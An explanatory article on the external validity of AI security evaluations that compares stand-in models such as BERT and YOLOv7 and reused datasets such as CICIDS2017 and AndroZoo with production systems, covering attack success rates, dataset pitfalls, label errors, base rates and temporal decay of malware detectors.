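# How far AI security results from open-source models and reused datasets apply to production systems

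## Security tests on stand-in models and what they are used to claim

A security evaluation tests how an AI system behaves when someone tries to make it fail, leak information or misbehave. Published evaluations often use a model that anyone can download and a dataset that other people collected earlier, usually for another purpose. Suppose researchers change a few words in each review in a public collection of film reviews, and find that BERT, a freely available language model, now labels most of the favourable reviews as unfavourable. They also paste small coloured patches into public street photographs until YOLOv7, a freely available object detector, misses the stop signs. They conclude from these two results that deployed AI is vulnerable to attack.

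Even if both experiments are sound, the conclusion about production systems may not follow from them. Production systems are deployed products as users and attackers meet them, including their models, filters, other software and human procedures. The researchers tested stand-in models, which are openly available models used in place of the ones inside products, on secondary datasets, which one group collects and another reuses. The example is fictional but typical. The review article *BERT* (2021) describes an attack named TextFooler, whose developers tested it on the BERT model and two older kinds of text classifier, using five public datasets that included the MR and IMDB collections of film reviews.

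### BERT and YOLOv7

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google released BERT and its code in October 2018 (*BERT*, 2018). BERT is an encoder, a model that classifies and compares texts but does not write them. It reads text as a sequence of up to 512 word pieces (*Beyond Token Limits*, 2025) from a vocabulary of 30,000, and produces a list of numbers for each piece and another for the whole sequence. A small added layer can turn this output into a label such as "favourable". Devlin and colleagues trained the model on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They selected 15 per cent of the pieces, hid most of those, and had the model predict the selected pieces from the words on both sides. Anyone can fine-tune BERT for a task by adjusting its parameters (110 million in the smaller version, 340 million in the larger) on labelled examples.

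Most people now use language models of a different design, the decoder-only models behind chatbots, which produce text from left to right. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) calls them the most accessible type for research and real-world applications. Encoders are still being developed, however. *NeoMME* (2026) lists ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT as updates of the family, and in October 2026 *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) added a model that takes inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Companies and laboratories use encoders to search document collections and filter training data because they are cheap to run over large volumes of text. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared matched encoders and decoders and found that encoders did better at classification and retrieval at sizes up to about a billion parameters. A study of an encoder can therefore still be relevant to current products, though a study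 of the 2018 BERT is less directly so.

YOLOv7 takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("stop sign", "person") and a confidence score. Wang, Bochkovskiy and Liao (2022), in *YOLOv7*, trained it from scratch on a single public dataset, the MS COCO collection of labelled photographs, and published the source code in July 2022. Its best version reached an average precision of 56.8 per cent, then the highest of any known detector that could process 30 or more images a second on their test hardware. Average precision combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. At least eight versions under the YOLO name have followed. Sapkota and Karkee (2025), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, a review revised in September 2026, trace them from YOLOv8 in 2023 to YOLO26 and YOLO27 in 2026. Earlier detectors propose many overlapping boxes and discard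 the surplus in a separate step. The larger YOLO27 models produce the final set directly, so an attack that works by disrupting that step would have no such step to disrupt. The preliminary scores for YOLO27 run up to 61.2, and Sapkota and Karkee advise caution until independent evaluations exist.

### Kinds of attack

Both halves of the opening example are evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the finished model alone and alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also covers poisoning, in which the attacker interferes earlier by planting or changing training data or by tampering with the model's parameters. Someone who posts thousands of mislabelled reviews in the hope that a company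 will train on them is attempting poisoning. In a privacy attack, the attacker may try to find out whether a particular person's review was in the training data, or to reconstruct the data itself. Vassilev and colleagues also count model stealing, which they call model extraction, as a privacy attack, because the attacker tries to recover confidential information about the model by sending queries and studying the answers.

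An attacker's options depend heavily on how much of the model they can see. White-box access exposes the model's parameters and internal workings, while black-box access only lets the attacker submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access covers the range in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples, receive a great deal of research attention. But when Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues surveyed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), ten named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, and only two named adversarial examples.

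### What a study measures

Evasion studies normally report an attack success rate as their main result. This is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, under a stated definition of success. The definition can change the result substantially. Suppose each attempt on a review succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If the researchers count attempts, they report 10 per cent. If they count reviews and allow ten tries at each, they report 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, for the same attack on the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that the meaning of "attack success rate" varies between studies and even within them. They treat the rate as an estimate, from a finite set of attempts, of a probability over a whole population of attempts. That population has to come from a threat model,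 the stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

We can write the probability that an attack succeeds as R(m, d, s, a), where m is the model, d is the data the attacker works on, s is the surrounding system (filters, other software, human checks) and a is the attacker. Suppose a website computes each film's score from the wording of its users' reviews. An attack succeeds if people read an altered review as praise but the site counts it against the film. The study in the opening example measures R(m₀, d₀, s₀, a₀), where m₀ is BERT, d₀ is the public reviews, s₀ is empty, and a₀ is someone with white-box access and plenty of time. The claim about the website concerns R(m₁, d₁, s₁, a₁), where m₁ is the site's own classifier, d₁ is the reviews its users post, s₁ is a spelling corrector and a limit on posts per account, and a₁ is an ordinary account holder.

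When s₀ is empty, fooling the model and distorting the film's score are the same event. In the product, an attack can fool the model without distorting the score, because the site may never count the mislabeled review. The goal therefore has to stay fixed while the other elements change, or the two values of R will measure different things.

The product also changes over time. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) contrasts research set-ups, where a data scientist works by hand with a static dataset on one machine, with production set-ups, where live data arrive continually and engineers monitor the model and retrain it as trends change. A rate measured for m₁ and d₁ therefore describes the product only at the time of the test.

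### Splitting the difference

The gap between the two rates splits exactly into parts if one swaps a single element at a time. The model's part, for instance, is R(m₁, d₀, s₀, a₀) − R(m₀, d₀, s₀, a₀). The next part starts from the combination where that one ended, the intermediate values cancel, and the parts add up to the whole gap. With invented numbers:

| Swap | Rate after the swap | Part of the difference |
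|---|---|---|
| None (the study) | 80% | |
| Model | 70% | −10 points |
| Data | 60% | −10 points |
| Surrounding system | 45% | −15 points |
| Attacker (now the product) | 5% | −40 points |

The last two rows seem to show that the attacker matters far more than the spelling corrector and the posting limit. Suppose instead that the first two swaps stay the same, but the last two are made in the opposite order, and that the ordinary account holder succeeds 30 per cent of the time against the site's model with no surrounding system.

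| Order of the last two swaps | System's part | Attacker's part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, then attacker | −15 | −40 | −55 |
| Attacker, then system | −25 | −30 | −55 |
| Average of both orders | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The system's part has grown from 15 points to 25, although nothing about the website has changed. The elements interact because an expert who knows about the spelling corrector chooses alterations that survive it. The corrector therefore reduces the expert's success only slightly, while it removes most of an ordinary user's misspellings. Even if the expert didn't adapt, the order would matter when measuring in percentage points, because a filter that stops half of all attempts lowers a rate of 80% by 40 points but a rate of 20% by only 10.

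*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same difficulty in explaining why a model's accuracy falls between two settings, such as two hospitals. It averages each element's contribution over every order in which the elements could be changed, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. This divides the difference fairly but requires far more measurements than a typical study has. Four elements with two states each give 16 combinations and 24 orders, and the researchers in the opening example measured one combination. Zhang and colleagues could estimate missing combinations by reweighting existing data because only the data changed in their problem. Reweighting BERT's results cannot produce another model's results, so researchers have to test the other model directly.

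The software around a model can also make a product easier to attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) evaluated deployed products with millions of users and found that weaknesses often lay in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate would not have removed these weaknesses. A product's model might therefore lower the attack success rate by 20 percentage points compared with the model in a study, while the surrounding system raises it by 20. The study and the product would then show the same rate, but only by coincidence, and the next software update could change the product's rate.

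### Attack transfer and generalisation of a finding

Researchers use "transfer" to mean that adversarial examples computed on one model, the surrogate, also work on another. The survey *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) reports that attackers built a surrogate and used its adversarial examples against Amazon and Google prediction services. Attack transfer is narrower than generalisation of a finding, which means that a study's conclusion also holds for systems, data or settings it did not test.

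Transfer and generalisation can occur independently. If none of the reviews that fooled BERT fools the website, but a new attack on the website's own model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the finding that attackers usually succeed has generalised even though the original attack did not transfer. If instead 5 per cent of the altered reviews fool the website and no other attack does better, the attack has partly transferred but the finding has not generalised. In terms of R, the use of a surrogate is a property of the attacker a, while generalisation concerns how the values of R at two different points are related.

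### Three strengths of claim

"Deployed AI is vulnerable" can mean several things that require different amounts of evidence. The weakest claim is that a vulnerability can exist. One adversarial example is enough to show this for the tested model, and it is a reason to look for the same vulnerability in similar products, but it does not show that any particular product has it.

A stronger claim is that one defence works better than another. This can be true in production even if the study's absolute rates are wrong there, as long as the defences rank in the same order. The order stays the same if the swaps shift both rates alike, but it can reverse if one defence repeats what the production system already does. Suppose that on BERT, defence A lowers the attack success rate from 80 to 40 per cent and defence B lowers it to 55. If A works mainly by correcting misspellings, and the website already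 corrects most of them, adding A there might lower the rate only from 20 to 19 per cent, while B might lower it to 12.

The strongest of the three claims is that a product fails at a given rate. Supporting it requires testing with the product's own model, data, system and attacker, or a defensible correction for each one that differs, as well as a definition of success that matches the harm in question. If the rates for both defences in the product are known, they also show how the defences compare, but the ranking alone does not give the rates.

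Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with medicine. If 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment and 40 per cent on the old one survive for three years, those figures describe the people in the trial. Calling the new treatment better means inferring something about patients outside the trial, and judging that three-year survival is the right measure when side effects and cost might matter too. External validity is the extent to which a conclusion holds beyond a study's own participants and conditions. Medical researchers try to enrol people who resemble their future patients, whereas the security researchers chose BERT and YOLOv7 because they were available, not as a sample of deployed products.

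### Why researchers use stand-ins anyway

Availability is a good reason to test on an open model, because a researcher who has the parameters can calculate which small change to an input moves the output furthest, and can test a defence against an attacker who knows everything about it. Vassilev and colleagues give this worst-case testing as the main purpose of white-box analysis. An attacker with white-box access can always ignore the extra information, so the best white-box attack on a given model, in a given system and on given data, does at least as well as the best black-box attack. A low white-box success rate therefore suggests that black-box attacks would also rarely succeed. However, researchers rarely know that they have found the best attack, and defences have repeatedly passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones. The comparison also applies only to attacks on the same model,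 so it doesn't show whether BERT is easier to fool than the website's classifier.

Researchers also use stand-in models because the experiments are easier to repeat. A later team can download the same BERT parameters that the first team attacked, whereas a company may retrain its model before anyone checks the result. Stand-in models are also cheaper to test. Devlin and colleagues report that any of their fine-tuning results can be reproduced in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, a rented Google processor. Black-box evasion often takes hundreds of queries for each adversarial example, and Vassilev and colleagues give fewer than 1,000 as typical of recent methods. An attack on 1,000 reviews might therefore need several hundred thousand queries. Researchers can routinely run that many on their own machines, but a commercial service would charge for them and may well block the account.

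Tests on live products can also hurt people. Several hundred thousand altered reviews would distort the film scores that the site's users rely on. Researchers who test traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars need controlled conditions, partly because nobody should put a doctored stop sign on a public road. A service's terms may forbid such probing, and researchers who do it without the owner's permission may face legal action. Evtimov and colleagues avoided the problem by examining systems inside their own organisation with full access, which few outside researchers can get.

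Occasionally, a study tests the same model that a product uses. One of the threat models in Bitton and colleagues' work covers a product built on a public model, where the attacker knows exactly which model it runs. If the company has not changed the parameters, a study of that public model can differ from the product only in the data, the surrounding system and the attacker.

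## How reused datasets were collected and labelled

Researchers who reuse a dataset inherit its creators' decisions about where to look for examples, how to label them, and what else to record. These decisions shape d₀, the data behind the attack success rate. Suppose a sarcastic film review praises two hours of "unforgettable" boredom, and the dataset wrongly labels it favourable. BERT also predicts "favourable". An attacker then swaps one word, and BERT's prediction changes to "unfavourable". The study counts this as a successful attack, although the new prediction is correct.

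Most measurements of such faults come from studies of detectors, models that separate malicious items from harmless ones. A detector's recall is the share of malicious items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. Many studies combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

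### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten recurring faults in published research. They skimmed ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and selected 30 that used machine learning prominently, on subjects ranging from malware to online scams. Two reviewers from a pool of six assessed each paper independently, then discussed it in front of a third, who could settle disputes. If they remained uncertain, they chose the milder rating. The reviewers revised their criteria twice and rechecked their finished reviews each time. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and values above 0.8 count as reliable.

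A shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was present throughout the experiments.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would be unavailable in practice | 57% |
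| Spurious correlations | The model learns cues unrelated to the security problem | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data | 10% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The study lacks a proper comparison with other methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen scores hide failures that matter in use | 33% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |
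| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in the laboratory and do not discuss practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the learning system itself | 17% |

If papers with partial problems are counted, sampling bias affected 90 per cent of the 30 papers and data snooping affected 73 per cent. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers' text discussed only 22 per cent of the instances. Arp and colleagues also contacted 135 of the papers' authors. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the papers, and all accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall.

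The percentages come from a hand-picked set of papers, mostly about detectors, so they are not estimates of how often studies of BERT or YOLOv7 have the same faults. The figure for wrong labels is probably too low even for these 30 papers. Reviewers counted a pitfall only when it was clear from the paper or its published data and code, and wrong labels are rarely noticeable until someone checks the labelled items themselves.

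Sampling bias, wrong labels and accidental cues usually enter with the dataset. Data snooping can too, if near copies of one item end up in both the training set and the test set. (Ageing data and earlier exposure to a public dataset are further causes.)

### Unrepresentative samples and accidental cues

AndroZoo is a public collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources, including the Google Play store and several Chinese app markets. About 80 per cent of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70 per cent of those that at least ten antivirus programs flag as malicious come from Chinese markets. If researchers use that threshold to select malware and sample harmless apps at random, the two groups differ in where they came from as well as in what they do.

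Arp and colleagues measured how a malware detector's results change when its harmless and malicious training apps come from different stores. They built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps, which came from Chinese markets in one dataset and from Google Play in the other. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using the app features of two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS. With malicious apps from Chinese markets, recall (the share of malicious apps detected) was 96.4 per cent for DREBIN and 88.3 per cent for OPSEQS. With malicious apps from Google Play, it was 84.6 and 73.4 per cent. DREBIN's accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 per cent, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless. One of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless was the web address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly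 learned to tell app stores apart.

A cue like this can also distort attack results. An attacker could evade such a detector by pasting the address into a malicious app, which would produce a high attack success rate in a study. The same trick might fail against a product trained on apps from a single store.

Arp and colleagues found accidental cues in three other areas, one of which is identifying programmers from their coding style. Researchers have tested systems for this on entries to Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Many entrants paste a personal template into every solution, including code that the solution never uses. When Arp and colleagues deleted unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48 per cent. After the methods were retrained on cleaned files, their accuracy was only 6 and 7 per cent below the original. The methods had used the templates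 because these were easy to recognise, but after retraining they could identify most programmers without them.

VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in program code. In its dataset, 115 of the 116 memory buffers of size 32 occurred in code without a vulnerability, so a model could nearly always label such code correctly from the number 32 alone. A much simpler classifier, with one-eighteenth as many parameters, looked only at short runs of symbols. It caught 96.3 per cent of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker caught 81.8 per cent at the same false positive rate.

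The last dataset recorded network traffic during a simulated infection with Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices. All harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began. Kitsune, a detector built from 13 neural networks, caught 88.2 per cent of malicious packets at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. A rule that only checked for an unusual number of packets in the last ten seconds caught 99.6 per cent, which shows how easy the recorded attack was to spot. Arp and colleagues do not claim that the rule would find Mirai on a real network, where an attack would probably make up a tiny part of the traffic.

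Simple comparison methods like these need little computation, as do explanation techniques, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. Someone still has to recognise that a suspicious feature is accidental, which is easier for a store's address than for a combination of punctuation marks. Researchers can also build a separate dataset from each source. When Arp and colleagues trained and tested DREBIN on one market at a time, its F1 score ranged from 0.807 to 0.879, compared with 0.885 on a random mixture from AndroZoo. Separating the markets removes the differences between them but leaves less data for each experiment, and it cannot remove a cue that all the markets share. Reweighting the sample requires knowing how likely each item was to enter it, which security researchers rarely know.

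### Wrong labels and the CICIDS2017 audits

Wrong labels can raise or lower a detector's score. If 5 per cent of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random, a perfect detector scores 95 per cent, and a detector that is really right 90 per cent of the time scores 86 per cent (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). Errors that follow a pattern can raise the score. Malware researchers often take their labels from antivirus programs. A detector trained on those labels may learn the programs' mistakes, and repeating them will count as correct on a test set labelled the same way.

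CICIDS2017 is a public dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity for testing network intrusion detectors. The institute simulated ordinary use and 14 classes of attack on a purpose-built network, then used a program to divide the recorded traffic into about 2.8 million flows, each meant to summarise one connection. Many studies used the dataset without checking it. In 2021, *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, by Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, examined the original packets and the program's source code.

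They found that the program ended flows too early. Most of these connections use TCP, in which each side sends a closing signal when it has finished, and the connection normally ends after both have done so. The program ended the flow at the first signal and turned the remaining packets into another flow with the same label. These extra flows made up 25.9 per cent of the dataset. A classifier could sort them by features that reflected how the attack software behaved and were unrelated to the attack.

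The labels were also faulty, because the makers marked every flow between an attacking and a victim machine during a set period as an attack, whether or not the attacker sent anything. In about two thirds of the "bot" flows, for instance, the controller refused an infected machine's attempt to connect, and the classifier had learned to recognise these refusals.

Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows and relabelled attack flows as harmless if the attacker sent no data in them. They then retrained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

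| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average, all classes | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

None of this showed in the overall score. Bot flows were about 7 in every 10,000 of the original dataset, so a detector could miss every one and its accuracy would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The scores for the rarest attacks mean little even after correction, because the test set contained only three SQL injection flows.

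The improvement for bots also depends on what counts as an attack. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector which classifies one connection at a time cannot identify a failed connection as part of a larger attack. But a network administrator might still want an alarm, because the refused connections came from infected machines. Relabelling also cannot repair an attack that the dataset's makers simulated badly. The software for one denial-of-service attack, DoS Hulk, was meant to hold connections to a web server open, but it sent requests for the server to close them. The random forest detected this ineffective attack with an F1 score of 0.99 before and after the corrections.

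*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* also reports duplicated and misordered packets and mislabelled attacks. *Network Intrusion Detection* describes a new program for extracting the flows that improved the results of every algorithm tested. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extends the audits to a successor dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

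Faults of this size matter when comparing detectors, whose scores often differ by only a point or two. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found that careful studies disagree about which intrusion-detection algorithm is best. One reports 99.9 per cent accuracy for random forests and 98 per cent for two kinds of neural network, while others rank neural networks first. Le thinks differences in study design are the most likely explanation, because they can change a score by more than the gaps between the algorithms.

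Full audits like the one of CICIDS2017 need experts who can read both the packets and the program that processed them. Checking a random sample by hand takes less work. If all 300 labels in a sample are right, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. This works poorly for rare classes. Only about one in 4,000 flows in CICIDS2017 is cross-site scripting, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, and auditors have to sample each class separately.

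Software can find some of the wrong labels. Arp and colleagues flipped 9.7 per cent of the labels in DREBIN's training data, and precision fell from 0.900 to 0.340. An automatic cleaning method found 84 per cent of the flipped labels, and precision recovered to 0.889. The exact size of the drop and recovery is uncertain because the reported F1 scores do not match the reported precision and recall, but F1 also fell and recovered. The flipped labels were random, and errors that follow a pattern may be harder to find. Arp and colleagues also warn against deleting doubtful items from the test set, since the remaining items may be easier to classify than those a detector will encounter in use. Checking labels, whether by hand or with software, also cannot add attacks that nobody recorded.

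### Near-duplicates in training and test sets

Datasets often contain groups of related items, such as successive frames of a video or versions of one malicious program. A random split puts members of the same group in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by memorising training items. For example, suppose half of the test items have a near copy in the training set. A model that gets all of those right but only 80 per cent of the new items still scores 90 per cent overall.

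A study of parking spaces provides an unusually detailed measurement. It is not a security study and involves no attacker. Yunganina Mamani, Ccori Coarite and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Learning Object Detectors for Real-Time Parking Occupancy Detection*, trained five object detectors to mark spaces as free, occupied or unavailable. Their 1,463 images came from one fixed camera on a university campus in Juliaca, Peru. After a conventional random split, 50.2 per cent of the test images shared a 15-minute window with training images, and a car parked through the window would appear in both. They then retrained the models on stricter splits, with these results for YOLOv8s, a small version of YOLOv7's successor:

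| How the test images differ from the training images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random split | 0.991 |
| Later days | 0.983 |
| Different camera view | 0.974 |
| Later days and different camera view | 0.883 |

Testing on later days removes the shared windows, but it lowered the score by only 0.0085. The score fell by 0.1085 on the strictest split, which also changed the camera view, so near-duplicates alone do not explain that fall. Yunganina Mamani and colleagues conclude that the model had largely memorised a fixed arrangement of spaces. Other differences may have contributed: about half of the spaces were occupied in the first part of the period but only about 8 per cent later, and the strictest split had slightly fewer training images than the split by camera view. Most of the fall came from occupied spaces, whose average precision dropped from 0.990 to 0.724. Average precision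 stayed at 0.988 for spaces marked unavailable, which never changed.

The clean split also changed which detector scored highest. On the random split, the five detectors were within 0.0055 of one another. Faster R-CNN, an older and slower design, came last on that split but first on the strictest one, with 0.933. A leak between training and test data can therefore undermine a claim that one model or defence is better than another, even if readers don't rely on the absolute scores.

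Researchers can avoid this problem by splitting data by source, keeping everything from one day, camera, programmer or malware family on the same side of the split. In a test of patches on stop signs, all frames of one street would stay together. This requires records of where each item came from, which a secondary dataset may lack. It also leaves fewer independent groups, which can make results less stable. The standard deviation between YOLOv8s training runs rose from 0.0004 on the random split to 0.0202 on the strictest one. Every image showed the same car park, so results from even the strictest split are weak evidence about other car parks.

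### What alarms mean when attacks are rare

Dataset makers often include a much higher share of attacks than a production system receives, because models need examples to learn from. About one flow in five in the original CICIDS2017 was labelled as an attack. A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, changes with the share of attacks even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. If p is the share of items that are attacks, t is recall and f is the false positive rate, then precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

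Take a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of harmless items. Out of 100,000 items, it would produce:

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

In the last row, staff would have to investigate about eleven alarms to find one attack. At that base rate, 90 per cent of alarms would be right only if the detector flagged no more than about one harmless item in 9,000. A test set with a few thousand harmless items is too small to show whether a detector meets that limit.

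An attack success rate is calculated only from attempted attacks, so it does not depend on how rare attacks are. But when a study proposes a filter as a defence, the rarity of attacks affects how many of the blocked inputs are false alarms. If one review in a thousand has been altered and the film website adopts a filter with the rates above, about ten of every eleven reviews it blocks will be unaltered.

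The remedy is to report recall and the false positive rate separately and calculate precision for the expected share of attacks. The calculation is easy, but the company may not know how many attacks it receives, particularly if its current defences miss most of them. It also assumes that both rates will be the same on the company's own data, but in the Android experiment recall fell when the malicious apps came from a different store.

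### Second datasets and samples from the intended setting

In cross-dataset testing, researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on another that different people collected. A cue that exists only in the first dataset then no longer helps the model. But the datasets need compatible features and definitions. If one team labels refused bot connections as attacks and another labels them as harmless, a detector's score will fall even if it has learned no accidental cues. Two datasets can also share a fault. Engelen and colleagues found that CSE-CIC-IDS2018, like CICIDS2017, has errors in how it divides traffic into flows, so a detector that had learned to recognise leftover packets in CICIDS2017 might find similar ones there and seem to generalise. Mixing the datasets does not solve this and can introduce new cues, as merging apps from different stores did.

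A small sample from the intended setting gives more direct evidence. Yunganina Mamani and colleagues ran their complete parking system live in three later 31-minute sessions, while people recorded the state of 15 spaces every minute. The system was right in 87.5 per cent of 930 daytime observations and 91.8 per cent of 465 at night. These figures show how often a user would have seen the right answer. They are not directly comparable with average precision, because the complete system also has to match each detection to a space and smooth out brief errors.

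The effective sample is smaller than the number of observations. If no car had moved during a session, its 465 observations would have covered only 15 different situations. The researchers' confidence interval for the daytime result, 85.2 to 89.5 per cent, is therefore probably too narrow.

Security researchers face a further difficulty because attacks are rare. If one item in a thousand is an attack, a random sample of 1,000 items has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. If someone checks the labels, such a sample can show roughly how often a detector flags harmless items, but it gives almost no information about recall. Researchers can add their own attacks to measure recall, but the result then depends on which attacks they choose.

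## What age and publication do to a dataset

A dataset with a fair sample and correct labels can still become misleading after publication. Suppose the public film reviews in the opening example date from 2011. They mention no films released since then and none of the newer slang, so a result on them may not hold for the reviews a site receives in 2026. Developers may also have trained newer language models on web pages that contain the old reviews, in which case a test partly measures what those models have memorised.

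### Time-ordered splits for malware detectors

In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured how detectors of malicious Android apps age. They sampled 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, dated from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10 per cent of them malicious. They tested three published detectors: DREBIN; a neural network that uses DREBIN's features; and MaMaDroid, which examines the calls between an app's functions.

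Researchers often test malware detectors on a random split of the dataset. This puts near-identical apps in both the training and test sets, and it lets a detector train on apps that appeared months after the ones it is tested on. A detector in use cannot train on future apps, and new malware families keep appearing.

Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates, because a detector could otherwise separate them by the Android functions that existed at the time. And the share of malicious apps in the test set must match the share in circulation, which they put at about 10 per cent after finding estimates between 6 and 18.8 per cent. They compared F1 scores from random splits with scores from training on 2014 and testing on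 2015 and 2016:

| Split | Malicious share in training and test sets | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time-ordered | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With a realistic share of malware, ordering the apps by date cut DREBIN's score by more than a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. With 90 per cent malware, ordering by date made little difference. A detector that called every app malicious would score 0.95 in that test, so almost no decay could show in the score. In the realistic test, DREBIN caught only about 48 per cent of new malicious apps on average over the two years, even though no one had altered them to evade it.

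To express performance over time in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate a score f for each of N months and take the area under the curve, which they call the Area Under Time:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)]/2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

f(xₖ) is the score in month k, and a perfect detector has an AUT of 1. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give the same AUT as a steady 0.7, so the AUT can't be used to tell when a detector fails. Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.64 for the neural network, 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid, although DREBIN beat the network in the first few months. MaMaDroid would have ranked first on the scores in the original publications, largely because its best score came from a test set with 86 per cent malware.

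These figures are for a detector that nobody updates for two years. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN every month on all the new apps, its AUT rose to 0.82, but they needed labels for 71,988 apps. Retraining it on only the 1 per cent of apps with the least certain predictions raised the AUT to 0.71 and required 709 labels. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand. At that rate, labelling all the apps would take about 900 days, and labelling the 709 would take about nine. A time-ordered result therefore applies to a product only if the researchers retrain their detector about as often as the company does, with a similar number of labels.

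### Newer apps and conflicting datasets

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, repeated the test over a longer period. They collected 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015 because AndroZoo had too few usable apps from then, and trained detectors on 2013 apps alone. One detector, which combines decision trees and examines an app's files without running it, had an F1 score of 91.6 per cent on apps from 2014, 40.3 per cent on those from 2016 and 2017, and 35.7 per cent on those from 2018 to 2025. Results varied widely between years in both later periods, and some detectors scored higher on the 2018 to 2025 apps than on those from 2016 and 2017.

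Kamol and colleagues also report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious app above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The same detector's AUC was still 84.0 per cent on the newest apps, so F1 may have fallen partly because the threshold for flagging an app was no longer right for them. Updating with 400 new labels a month also helped. One method kept F1 at 70.5 per cent on the newest apps, although another reached only 20.6 per cent.

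A test can be unreliable even when its apps are in date order. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, that both meet the three conditions and cover 2014 to 2018. DREBIN, trained on each year and tested on the next, had an average AUT of 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. The datasets drew on different app stores and used different kinds of date. APIGraph counted an app as malicious if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged it, and Transcendent if at least 4 did.

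The choice of test year even changed which detector scored higher. On the Transcendent dataset, the detector MalScan scored lower than DREBIN on apps from 2015, 2016 and 2017 but higher on apps from 2018 (0.83 to 0.80). Researchers who tested only on 2018 would have preferred MalScan, although it averaged 0.56 over the four years. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. They recommend reporting the average and spread over several successive splits, but found tests on different splits for only seven of the 42 Android malware datasets they surveyed.

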